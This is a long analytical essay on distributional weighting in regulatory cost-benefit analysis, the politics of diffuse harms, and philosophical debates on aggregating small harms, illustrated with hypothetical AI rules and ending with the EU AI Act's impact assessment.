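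The potential compensation test, which checks whether a policy's winners could compensate its losers, avoids comparing people's well-being by comparing only sums of money. Acland and Greenberg concede that a cost-benefit analysis used for this test must not be weighted, because a weighted total can be positive even when the winners couldn't compensate the losers. But the unweighted total doesn't measure welfare, so officials can't use it to judge how much a fairer policy would reduce welfare.

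They answer by comparing groups instead of individuals. Two anglers with the same income might pay the same for a fishing trip even if one enjoys it far more. This difference doesn't matter when an analyst compares thousands of people on each side, as long as neither group has a larger share of people who are easily pleased. They admit that no evidence could test this assumption, because any test would need the missing measure of well-being.

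The audits give some idea of how wrong the assumption would have to be. At an elasticity of 1.4, a dollar is worth about seven times as much to an applicant household as to an owner household, and the rule needs a ratio of only 1.5 to pass. It would fail only if owners were about 4.6 times as good as applicants at turning money into well-being at the same income. But if the customers pay, a difference of 18 percent would be enough. Robbins's objection is therefore much more serious when those who pay and those who benefit have similar incomes.

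People may also differ in how fast money loses its value for them, and comparisons of their well-being then depend on the incomes at which the analyst assumes they are equally well off. Hammitt describes two conventions. If the analyst assumes that a cautious person and a bold one are equally well off at one low income and one high income, the cautious person is better off at every income in between. If the analyst instead assumes that they are equally well off at the poverty line, and value an extra dollar equally there, the cautious person is worse off at every other income.

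### Priority for the worse off

Adding up well-being treats a gain as equally valuable whoever receives it. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who defended distributional weighting in The Regulatory Review's *Factoring Equity into Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2021), would also give priority to the worse off. On this view, called prioritarianism, an improvement in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has less of it, even after the adjustment for the falling value of a dollar. The social welfare function becomes

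W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. A person's weight is then the value of an extra dollar to that person, multiplied by the value to society of an extra unit of that person's well-being.

At an elasticity of 1, the audits break even if median-income customers bear the cost. Suppose well-being is zero at an income of $10,000, and a unit of well-being counts half as much for someone who has twice as much well-being. The applicants' weight rises from 1.5 to about 1.88, and the audits have a weighted gain of $30 million a year. If well-being is zero at $1,000 instead, the gain is $12 million. Analysts who give priority to the worse off have to decide which income corresponds to zero well-being, because they need to know people's total well-being and not just how much they gain.

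Acland and Greenberg support weights that reflect the falling value of an extra dollar as income rises, but they oppose equity weights, which give extra weight to the well-being of the poor. They compare two policies. One gives the wealthy 100 units of well-being and takes 25 from the poor, and the other takes 100 from the wealthy and gives the poor 75. If the well-being of the poor counts double, both policies score 50. An official who sees only the score can't tell that the first policy raised total well-being and widened the gap between rich and poor, while the second lowered total well-being and narrowed the gap.

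Acland and Greenberg would instead report the equity weight at which the result changes sign, which is 4 for the first policy and 1.33 for the second. The audits would have such a threshold if customers paid for them and the elasticity were only 0.6. The applicants' gain would then count as $102 million against a cost of $120 million, and the rule would pass if the official cared at least 18 percent more about the applicants' well-being than the customers'. It is easier for an official to judge whether they care that much more than to choose an exact weight. Acland and Greenberg accept that they have no reply to someone who thinks priority for the worse off is part of what makes an outcome good, because that person has no use for a separate figure for total well-being.

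If weights depend on judgment, they need not be based only on income. Hammitt expects older people to get lower weights than younger people with the same income, partly because older people have fewer years left to spend it. An agency could in principle also give more weight to disabled applicants whom the screening tools wrongly reject. But Hammitt cites a proof by the economist Itai Sher that if officials choose weights by whatever characteristics seem to justify them, they can end up ranking one policy above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. They avoid this only if the weights all come from one consistent social welfare function.

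### Who should decide

Viscusi objects to the welfare function mainly because OMB chose it. In his view, the weights reflected the Biden administration's idea of social welfare rather than society's, and any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would have removed them. He recalls Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist, advising that economists can estimate a policy's effects on steelworkers and dairy farmers but have no special expertise in deciding which group should come first.

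Many leading practitioners took a similar position. In *Former SBCA presidents on Circular A-4* (2023), past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, the field's professional association, and editors of its journal wrote as individuals to the head of OIRA. They supported an update to the circular but asked OMB to rely on "widely accepted principles and objective evidence", and they unanimously opposed the weights. Nearly all of the society's past presidents signed. Glenn Blomquist, then the most recent past president, would have signed too, but he explains in *Advice on Guidance* that he and the sitting president stayed off the letter so that nobody would mistake it for the society's official position.

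The letter is strong evidence that the weights were not accepted practice, but weaker evidence that they were wrong, because economists who support them don't necessarily lead that society. Two months earlier, the economists who signed the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023) praised OMB's revisions as long overdue.

According to the LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis*, there is no direct evidence on whether the public would accept explicit weights. Americans might object to officials counting some people's benefits more than others', or they might pay no attention.

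### The case for using taxes instead

The most influential objection to weighting is that, although money is worth more to the poor, taxes are a more efficient way to get it to them. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994).

Suppose a rule requiring audits would cost owners $120 million and give applicants benefits worth $80 million. If the government instead taxed the owners $120 million and paid the applicants $80 million, both groups would be as well off as under the rule, and the government would have $40 million left over. The tax would discourage owners from earning more, but a rule whose costs rise with income would do so just as much. By this reasoning, a government should choose the rules with the highest unweighted net benefits and leave redistribution to the tax system.

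The law professor David Weisbach argues in *Distributionally Weighted Cost–Benefit Analysis* (2015) that regulators would redistribute income worse than the tax authorities, because they specialize in areas like air quality or road safety and none would know what the others were doing. Viscusi questions the legitimacy of weights because Congress passes tax and welfare laws, while OMB put its weights in a footnote. He also warned that courts might strike down rules that depended on weights. A federal appeals court once overturned an Energy Department rule because the department had taken its discount rate from OMB guidance that didn't explain the rate.

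The main reply is that the compensating payments seldom happen. Zachary Liscow argues in *Redistribution for Realists* (2022) that voters judge taxes separately from other policies and resist redistribution through them, so Congress doesn't compensate poor people for the harm that efficient rules cause them. Daniel Hemel, who holds a similar view, tested weighting on a real regulation requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Hahn and Muller (2023) report in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* that Hemel tried different values of a statistical life for rich and poor people as well as different weights. The reply seems correct for the job-screening audits, because the official deciding on the rule has no power to tax the owners, and the applicants get nothing if the official rejects the audits.

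The tax argument is also weaker when a rule's costs don't depend on income. The owners of six companies bear the cost of the audits, whatever else they earn, so the audits may discourage work less than an income tax would. The audits cost $120 million and deliver $80 million of benefits, so a third of the value is lost. If the tax system would lose more than that, the audits would be the better way to help applicants.

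*Justifying Redistributive Regulations* points out that the argument doesn't apply to rules that carry out transfer programs, for instance by setting the terms of healthcare, housing or nutritional assistance. It makes little sense to ignore distribution in these rules on the grounds that transfers will take care of it, because the rules are themselves part of the transfer system.

The objection is still right that weights as steep as OMB's could approve some very wasteful rules. At an elasticity of 1.4, a rule would pass if it cost the owners $1 for every 15 cents that applicants gained. A tax-funded payment would almost certainly get more than 15 cents of each dollar to applicants. To avoid this problem, an analyst could weight applicants' dollars by what it costs to get a dollar to them through the tax system, instead of by what the dollar is worth to them. If a third of the money were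 lost on the way, that weight would be 1.5, and the audits would break even.

### Whether agencies could do it

The former presidents also wrote that in most cases agencies "do not have the experience or tools" for weighting. Daniel Acland, who worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024, replies in the 2025 Equitable Growth paper with worked examples, including the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register. The FDA published that analysis in December 2024 with a proposed rule on testing talc cosmetics for asbestos.

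Agencies rarely know the incomes of the people a rule affects, so Acland builds a substitute group from large surveys. For a proposed rule on heat at work, he selected people with hot jobs in hot states from a Census Bureau survey. He then needed a measure that rises in proportion to each person's benefit, such as hours of exposure. The measure's scale doesn't matter because he calculates only the ratio of the weighted total to the unweighted one. An analyst could do the same for the audits with survey data on recent job seekers, assuming that each gains in proportion to the number of applications they send.

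Heat-exposed workers unexpectedly had roughly average incomes, and weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29. For the talc rule, consumers both gained and paid, but the costs fell on poorer consumers than the benefits did. Consumers' costs had a weight of 1.96 and their benefits 1.40, so a rule that brought them $10 million and cost them $9 million would have made them worse off after weighting.

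A third rule would have raised pay for teachers in Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children. Many of the teachers have higher-earning partners, and the teachers' weight was only 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the taxpayers who bore the cost. Acland reports that weighting raises the benefit-cost ratio from 0.62 to 1.015. His published figures don't quite support this, because multiplying the $1.18 billion gain by 0.71 gives about $840 million, not the $980 million he reports, and the weighted cost is $960 million.

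The talc analysis also suggests that the weight on costs to AI companies depends on who owns them. Acland expected costs to shareholders to count for little, but their weight was 1.03, because nonprofit organizations hold almost 40 percent of US shares. He assumed that nonprofits' losses fall evenly on the whole population, which gave those losses a weight of 2.04, while households that own shares had a weight of 0.45. If the six vendors were listed companies with typical shareholders, their $120 million would count as about $124 million instead of $30 million, and most of the weighted gain from the audits would disappear. If a few founders owned the vendors, the weight would be far lower.

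Evenly spread effects have a weight of 2.04 rather than one, because the very high weights at the bottom of the income scale more than offset the low ones at the top. Burlile and Maniloff (2024), in *Equity weighting increases valuations when using real-world data*, also found an average weight above one. An agency that weighted the public's benefits but left its own costs unweighted would therefore make almost any rule look better, so analysts must weight both.

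Acland limits the damage from extreme weights by keeping all weights between 0.2 and 5. He admits that these limits are arbitrary but wants analysts to agree on a pair soon so that their results are comparable. The lower limit would matter for AI companies with very rich owners. If owners earning $1 million a year paid the $120 million for the audits, it would count as about $3 million under OMB's formula and $24 million with the lower limit.

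Fraas and colleagues, who include Viscusi and a former head of OIRA, are more cautious about data and modeling. They suggest that agencies work with the National Science Foundation on sample analyses of various kinds of rules, which other analysts could copy. Starting with sample analyses is sensible because analysts preparing one for software rules would have to determine who owns the vendors and how much of the cost the vendors pass on, and every later analysis of an AI rule could use the answer.

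Until that happens, interested parties would supply many of the estimates. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Using Distributional Weights in Circular A-4 Would Encourage Wasteful Rent-Seeking* (2023) warns that groups would spend money to win a larger share instead of producing anything. The weighted total for the audits falls sharply if customers bear the cost, so the vendors would have good reason to pay for studies showing that customers do.

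### Positions in between

Several critics of weights want agencies to say much more about distribution. *Efficiency and Equity in Regulation* (2023) argues that agencies need not choose between the two goals and that they now serve both badly, partly because they don't measure who gains and loses. Graham and Noe (2026), two former OIRA officials, also ask what kind of distributional analysis should accompany the unweighted total of costs and benefits.

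Viscusi proposes a standard table in which every agency would report costs and benefits for the same income groups, set by OMB. Agencies then couldn't choose categories that made a rule look good, and readers could compare rules. Over time, researchers could also infer weights from officials' decisions, which Viscusi thinks would be more legitimate than using a formula. He disputes that the data are unobtainable, because he and a colleague analyzed more than 200 toxic waste sites after officials told them it was impossible. The table's one weakness is that an official could read it and still follow the unweighted total.

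Another compromise is to keep the ordinary total as the main estimate and use weights to test it. Acland and Greenberg suggest skipping the weights when a rule has positive net benefits and helps the poor, or has negative net benefits and hurts them. Of the 26 evaluations of welfare-to-work programs they examined, 16 fit this description. In one of the others, participants lost $2,238 each and everyone else gained $2,605 per participant, so any weight above about 1.2 on the participants would reverse the result. The audits also need the test, since applicants gain but the total is negative. An assessment could report the minus $40 million along with the break-even elasticity for each group that might pay. This would give officials most of what they need without committing them to an elasticity of 1.4.

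A third approach is to value equal risks equally, as agencies already do for deaths. Viscusi has supported this for decades and argues that it redistributes a good deal. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, the standard value of a statistical life is 1.9 times the value that workers at the 10th percentile of income would choose for themselves, and 1.4 times the value that those at the 25th would choose.

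Viscusi also disputes OMB's reason for exempting deaths from the weights, since most labor-market studies find that willingness to pay for safety rises much more slowly with income than OMB assumed. For the weights to cancel out, the value of a statistical life would have to be $47 million for a household with an income of $200,000 and $444 million for one with an income of $1 million. He concludes that either the weights are too steep or OMB should have weighted deaths as well. The circular is inconsistent on this point, though people can still value everyone's life equally without deriving that from a formula about income.

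Using the same value per death prevented for every income group doesn't always help the poor, however. Hahn and Muller show that a low-income group's preference for the average value depends on its share of the costs. Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 would value preventing a death at $8 million, and a rule prevents deaths at $10 million each. The rule passes at the standard value of $12 million. The household gains if other people pay, but it would be better off without the rule if households like it bear more than 80 percent of the cost.

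For AI rules, it matters which harms are valued equally for everyone. Viscusi would value everyone's risk of death equally but not their property, because equal values for property would give expensive houses too little protection and cheap ones too much. Losing a job because of faulty software resembles both cases. Lost wages differ from person to person, as house prices do, but many people would say everyone has the same claim to a fair hearing.

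## Concentrated gains and diffuse harms

OMB's weights and Viscusi's uniform values both respond to differences in income. But many harms that AI rules target fall on people with ordinary incomes, each of whom loses very little. If the 4 million job applicants had household incomes around $75,000, the national median, and pension savers with similar incomes owned the six vendors, every weight would be one and the audits would have a net cost of $40 million at any elasticity. Acland found an average weight of about 2 for effects spread evenly over the population, but the very poor people in it raise that average. Weights also can't correct for a harm that an agency leaves out because $20 a person seems too small to estimate.

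Poor people can also suffer concentrated harms. If 2,000 warehouse workers earning $25,000 a year each lost $1,000 because of a scheduling tool, their $2 million loss would count as about $9.3 million under the 2023 formula. Officials would probably hear about it, because a worker who loses $1,000 has good reason to complain.

### Why small losses go undefended

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to defend interests that all their members share. Economists had tended to assume that people with a common interest would act on it, as Olson (2008) recounts in the dictionary entry *collective action*. Olson objected that a group's success benefits every member, including those who did nothing to help. A farmer gets the higher price that a tariff brings whether or not he paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it. His dues alone almost certainly won't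 decide whether the tariff passes, so if he is self-interested he keeps the money.

Each member of a group has less reason to act for it as the group grows. If the members are identical, one who acts gets a tenth of the gain in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. Suppose a $3 million lobbying campaign would make the government 20 percentage points less likely to adopt the job-screening audits. The average vendor has $20 million a year at stake, so the campaign is worth $4 million to it in the first year alone, and the vendor would pay for the whole campaign by itself.

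Together, the applicants have $80 million at stake. A $3 million campaign that made the audits 20 percentage points more likely would be worth $16 million to them and would cost each of them 75 cents. But every applicant would benefit whether or not they donated, and a single donation would improve the odds so little that it would be worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent to the donor.

Olson thought that large groups organize only when they can offer members something that nonmembers can't get. Unions make membership a condition of employment, and doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Job applicants have nothing like this to offer each other, and they leave the group as soon as they find work. Olson noted that the unemployed are not organized anywhere. He added that educated and established people have better access to such incentives, so poor people often have trouble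 organizing as well.

The claim that people won't contribute to a shared cause is too pessimistic if taken literally. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose research documented many groups that cooperate successfully, notes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Many people give money to civil rights and privacy groups without expecting anything back. But the imbalance remains as long as people give much less than their shared stake would justify.

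Sometimes one organization bears enough of a diffuse harm to act alone. The legal scholar Noam Kolt describes how Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable, were often wrong and were too numerous for the forum to check. The forum had its own pages to protect, but nobody has a comparable stake in the accuracy of the web as a whole. Kolt argues that the companies building AI systems have little incentive to prevent such harms because they don't bear them.

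### Wilson's four patterns

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the contrast between concentrated and diffuse effects to sort regulatory politics into four patterns. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, summarizes them. The general examples below come from a Stanford handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the AI examples are invented.

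| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | General example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | Telecommunications | Fees that AI developers pay to news publishers |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial | Closing tax loopholes | Audits of job-screening tools |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client | Rivers and harbors projects | A tax break for data centers |
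| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare | Tax-funded AI tutors in every school |

Adopting the audits takes what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A legislator, journalist or campaigner has to take up the applicants' cause, often after a scandal, because the applicants won't organize themselves. Repealing the audits would be client politics, since the vendors would gain a lot and each applicant would lose a little. Adoption and repeal can fall into different categories because Wilson classified changes in policy, as Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. A vendor that loses the fight over adoption can therefore push for repeal once the scandal has faded.

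DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows who will gain and who will pay. The audits are an example. If the vendors pass the cost on to employers' customers, costs and benefits are both diffuse, and the politics should be majoritarian. But the vendors would probably still fight the rule, because they pay first and can't be sure how much they will recover.

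Wilson's four patterns also leave out whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, as his former student Paul Quirk points out in *Jim Wilson* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Quirk considers this essential for understanding policy in a polarized country. An AI rule that becomes a partisan cause can attract supporters and opponents who have no money at stake.

### From the consultation to the total

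If an agency consulted the public on the audits, each of the six vendors would probably send a long reply with engineers' estimates. If one applicant in 10,000 wrote, the agency would also get 400 letters, mostly from people who had lost out on a job and couldn't say whether the software was to blame. An assessment needs figures, and the vendors would supply nearly all of them despite being far outnumbered. *The Costs of Interest Representation*, a study from Leiden University, describes information as a resource that interest groups trade with policymakers, and quotes another scholar who calls it the "currency in lobbying".

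Only the vendors know what an audit would cost them, and they gain from overstating it. If the true cost were $70 million and they reported $120 million, the calculated net benefit would be minus $40 million instead of plus $10 million. Proving the overstatement would cost far more than the $20 at stake for any one applicant.

The bias can also favor the rule. Audit firms would earn much of the $120 million, so they have reason to lobby for the rule, produce optimistic figures on how many errors audits catch, and recommend the most expensive kind of audit. An agency that wants a neutral figure could pay for trial audits at one or two vendors before it proposes the rule.

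The choice of what to measure probably matters more than any exaggeration. Compliance costs show up in invoices, but measuring the benefits takes a study, and small effects need large studies. The audits cut each applicant's chance of wrongly losing a job by one in a thousand, for example from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. At those rates, a study comparing 10,000 applicants screened by audited software with 10,000 screened by unaudited software would find, on average, about ten fewer wrongful rejections in the audited group, but chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 30. Detecting the effect reliably would take roughly 740,000 applicants in each group.

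An agency with a few months and a small staff won't run that study. It will describe the applicants' gain in words, as the European Commission did with most of the benefits when it assessed its AI Act, so it will report a net cost of $120 million for the audits.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette reports in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) that American monitoring of pesticides ignored their effects through the food chain and in combination with each other, because those effects were difficult and costly to determine.

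### Adding up tiny harms

Once analysts have measured a diffuse harm, cost-benefit analysis counts it in full by adding up the losses of everyone affected, however small each loss is. This favors large publics over small groups, and philosophers disagree about whether it is right.

Suppose an AI company wants to train a model on the private messages of 200 million people, each of whom would pay 50 cents to prevent it, or $100 million in all. The model would bring gains worth $60 million, so the plan fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. That seems reasonable if the gains are profits, but it is harder to accept if the model would detect a rare disease early enough to save five people, whose lives agencies would also value at a total of $60 million.

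The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended adding up tiny harms. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined 1,000 torturers who each press a button that worsens a victim's pain by too little to notice. By the end the victim is in agony. Parfit concluded that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, and that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people.

Public information can degrade in the same way. If 1,000 websites each publish some unchecked AI-written articles, no single site makes the web noticeably worse, but together they might waste ten minutes a year for each of 100 million readers, or about 1,900 years of people's time in total.

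Parfit later dropped part of his argument, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that we never need to appeal to the combined effects of people's acts. A regulator can do without that appeal as long as each website's own tiny effect counts.

Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit that tiny effects matter but thinks his examples are too tidy to be useful, because in real cases nobody knows how many others are contributing, and each contributor can claim that the rest aren't. About 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962, and thousands of them or their survivors later claimed compensation. She reports that courts had compensated only ten men, because claimants had to prove a chain of causes. She also objects that Parfit reduces harm to pain, although people can be harmed without feeling it or knowing about it, as happens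 in most losses of privacy.

She proposes asking instead how much an act raises the risk of harm. If training on the messages gave each person a one in 100,000 chance of having something damaging exposed, about 2,000 of the 200 million people would be harmed, and each would lose much more than 50 cents' worth. An analyst can estimate the number of victims without knowing who they will be.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects simply adding up gains and losses across people. Under his contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and objections must be based on what happens to individuals, not on totals. Bertram (2006) quotes his best-known example in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, with a crushed hand and painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means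 interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should act at once, however many people are watching. Bertram jokes that this fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

For the private messages, this reasoning favors the five patients, since each stands to lose their life and nobody else stands to lose more than 50 cents' worth of privacy. But if the gain is instead $60 million in profit for a single founder, comparing people one by one also seems to favor the founder, who has more at stake than any of the 200 million. A principle that protects a lone victim can therefore also protect a company's owner, who is often the party with the most at stake in disputes over AI rules. Scanlon could reply that people may object to the plan because they never agreed to it, whatever the size of their loss, and this seems a better objection than the loss of 50 cents' worth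 of privacy.

Parfit's argument against refusing to add up small effects is especially relevant to governments because they make the same kind of choice many times. He considered the principle that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of others one more minute. Applying this principle once for each person in a community of just over a million would give everyone an extra year, but choosing the minutes every time would give everyone about two years. Similarly, an agency that ignored a 50-cent loss to everybody in each of 1,000 decisions would leave everybody $500 worse off.

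Scanlon himself has become less sure, writing in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifying actions to others may well have been a mistake.

Alastair Norcross goes further than Parfit, arguing in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He builds a chain of comparisons in which some number of severe injuries is worse than one death, a larger number of slightly milder injuries is worse than those, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. Anyone who accepts every link, and that "worse than" carries over from one link to the next, has to accept that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

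Norcross thinks most people already act as if enough small benefits can outweigh some deaths. They don't demand a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, although it would save many lives and the only loss would be some convenience. One objection is that drivers accept the risk, but he replies that the victims include children and people who die from air pollution.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) reaches the same conclusion through risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying, because five of them would probably die. Yet most people would run that risk to avoid a day-long headache. The argument closely fits the case of the private messages. If agencies value preventing a death at $12 million, that implies people would pay 50 cents to avoid a 1 in 24 million risk of death. If each of the 200 million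 people regards the loss of privacy as about as bad as that risk, the total loss is equivalent to about eight deaths, which is more than five.

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, also finds it inconsistent to accept tiny risks of death to cure headaches while refusing to let many headaches outweigh a life. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) argues against Norcross that the chain depends on a false assumption and that the analogy with speed limits is dubious. But the argument from risk is harder for a regulator to escape, because agencies derive the value of a statistical life from these choices about small risks.

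### Counting only the claims that are large enough

Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a middle position, which he first set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014). A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Under his rule, an official should ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then choose the option that satisfies the largest total of the remaining claims. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

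Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that a claim counts if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, allowing for a reasonable degree of self-interest. Someone may spend their money on preventing their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

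In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, 64 percent would add up paraplegias but not headaches, a pair of answers that only this view supports. About 4 percent would add up both, and 31 percent wouldn't add up either. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question probably took part more often than others.

In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments for the Medicaid health program by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged. This is evidence that people dislike adding up small benefits without limit when the total is weighed against a life, but it doesn't show that they would mind when it is weighed against money.

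On Voorhoeve's view, the 50-cent losses don't count against the five patients, so the company may use the messages. The losses probably do count against the founder's $60 million, because most people could sympathize with someone who wouldn't hand over private messages to make a stranger rich. If 60 million pension savers each gained $1 instead, all the claims would be small, and the official could add them up and reject the plan. Who ultimately receives a company's profits therefore matters even to people who don't care about income weights.

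Diffuse harms often fall less evenly than an average suggests. Voorhoeve notes that a cold can turn into a life-threatening infection, so a policy on colds in a large population is partly a policy on serious illness. Similarly, the audits give each applicant $20 of protection on average, but without the audits 4,000 people a year would wrongly lose a job. Those people have strong claims, and an assessment that reported only the $20 average would leave them out.

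The middle position creates a problem when applied to regulation, because the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Voorhoeve describes an official who can save one person from death, 1,000 people from paraplegia, or a billion people from losing a finger. He assumes that a lost finger can be weighed against paraplegia but not against death. The official should then save the 1,000 if all three options are available, but the billion if saving the one life becomes impossible. Voorhoeve replies that a promise can likewise rule out some of a person's options, even if the person ends up doing something better than keeping it. That may be a good answer in ethics, but a regulator chooses which options to list, and could change the result by adding one that nobody intends to adopt.

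Bundling choices together creates another problem. Suppose that 1,000 paraplegias only just outweigh one death, and that a million lost fingers only just outweigh one paraplegia. An official making the two choices separately would prevent the 1,000 paraplegias and the million lost fingers. If the choices are combined, the death makes the fingers too small to count, so the official compares one death plus one paraplegia with 1,000 paraplegias. The death and the single paraplegia now weigh more, which reverses both decisions. Governments often combine several AI measures in one bill, and it would be odd if that changed which of them were justified.

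Philosophers still disagree about how serious such reversals are. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2023) accepts that they are unavoidable but denies that they are devastating. According to Kirsten Mann's *The relevance view*, Patrick Tomlin finds deeper inconsistencies in Voorhoeve's rule. Mann (2026) defends a developed version of the rule against prominent objections.

The dispute matters less for most AI rules than it first appears, because their main costs are financial and spread over shareholders, customers or taxpayers. Officials are then comparing small losses with other small losses, and both Parfit's and Voorhoeve's views allow them to add these up. The views diverge when a rule would protect many people from a slight harm by leaving a few people with a terrible one. An official facing that choice would need to know how many people would be badly harmed on each side,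 which a single dollar total doesn't show.

### Diffuse gains from AI

People can also lose small gains without noticing. Joshua Levine makes this case in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that in the short run, regulation takes money to administer and reduces firms' output. In the long run, he argues, it also prevents some products from ever being developed, which might include a life-saving drug or an earlier warning of a natural disaster.

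These losses are at least as hard to see as the applicants', because employers would not write to the agency about a product that never existed. Suppose the audits discouraged a seventh company from launching a cheaper screening tool that would have saved 2 million small employers $15 a year each. The net total would fall from minus $40 million to minus $70 million.

Officials may also be biased against such gains. DeLong, citing Wilson's book, reports that FDA officials feared approving a harmful drug more than the deaths of patients whom a drug awaiting approval might have saved. The press reports misdiagnoses by AI tools but usually not deaths that a better tool would have prevented.

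Companies speak up for some of these diffuse gains because they hope to profit from them, while diffuse harms lack such an advocate. But existing companies have no reason to defend competitors that don't exist yet. Levine expects complicated audit requirements to benefit large AI firms and compliance businesses at the expense of startups and open-source developers. Industry replies to a consultation could therefore exaggerate the costs to established vendors and leave out the costs to newcomers.

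Levine's evidence that the lost gains are large is weaker than the argument that they exist. He compares the United States with Europe, where regulation is more cautious. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and three are European. But American firms were far ahead before Europe's main data protection law took effect in 2018, and differences in investment and market size also affect the gap. Levine also cites projections that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent, but these don't estimate how much of that gain any particular rule would prevent.

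An assessment could include such losses if someone estimated them for each rule. A rule with a 1 in 100 chance of delaying a treatment that would have saved 1,000 people causes ten expected deaths, valued at $120 million, the same as the cost of the audits. The estimate would be rough, but so is the $20 for each applicant, and an agency that publishes either figure should be willing to publish both.

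The ethical question of whether small effects can be added up to outweigh large ones applies to gains as well as harms. Patients who would die waiting for a treatment have claims as strong as anybody's, and on Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views those claims could outweigh any number of slight losses of privacy. Those views give no such priority to cheaper services. An official who dismisses a 50-cent loss of privacy as too small to count should also dismiss a 50-cent saving on a subscription, and such savings probably make up much of the economic gain that critics of regulation expect from AI.

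## How the EU assessed its AI Act

When the European Commission drafted the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, it had to weigh costs to firms against small or uncertain harms to many people. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants. The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal in April 2021. Officials estimated the cost of the paperwork to the nearest euro and recommended the law without quantifying the protection people would gain. EU rules allowed this because they don't require officials to choose the option with the highest net benefits.

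### What the Better Regulation rules require

Commission staff must assess significant effects in words and, where possible, in numbers. Under the European Commission's toolbox, they can choose among several methods, including cost-benefit analysis, and should match their effort to the likely size of the effects. Under the Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2017), which applied to the AI assessment, staff compared options by effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other EU policies. The Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) replaced that text in November 2021, after the AI proposal.

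Multi-criteria analysis, another method in the toolbox, does not require a common unit such as money. Staff choose criteria, score each option on them, and decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose officials compare yearly audits of job-screening tools with occasional spot checks, on a scale from 0 to 3. The audits score 3 for protecting applicants, 0 for low cost and 2 for ease of enforcement. The spot checks score 1, 2 and 1. If the criteria count equally, the audits total 5 points and the spot checks 4. If low cost counts double, the audits total 5 and the spot checks 6. Officials still have to decide how much applicants' protection matters compared with vendors' money, but they express that decision in points.

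The weights in this method apply to criteria, not to people as distributional weights do. The Commission's rules have no counterpart to OMB's formula and set no official elasticity. They don't appear to forbid a weighted estimate, since staff can choose their method, but EU assessments hardly ever include one. The Commission does calculate effects by income for some policies. According to its *Distributional impact assessment* page, it uses EUROMOD, a model of taxes and benefits, for selected reforms in member countries. EUROMOD is much better suited to a change in child benefit than to a rule on hiring software.

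The European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox* gives more specific attention to small firms than to income distribution. It has a separate "SME test" for small and medium-sized enterprises, in which officials identify the small firms a law would affect, consult them, estimate their costs and consider lighter rules for them. It covers income distribution in a single tool along with employment, working conditions and social protection. Officials can therefore assess in detail how a law affects firms of different sizes while including little about how it affects households with different incomes.

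The Commission uses a legal test to assess effects on fundamental rights. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Commission requires staff to check every legislative proposal against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) tells staff to look early for any limits a proposal would place on rights, gather evidence on whether those limits are necessary and proportionate, and consider less intrusive alternatives.

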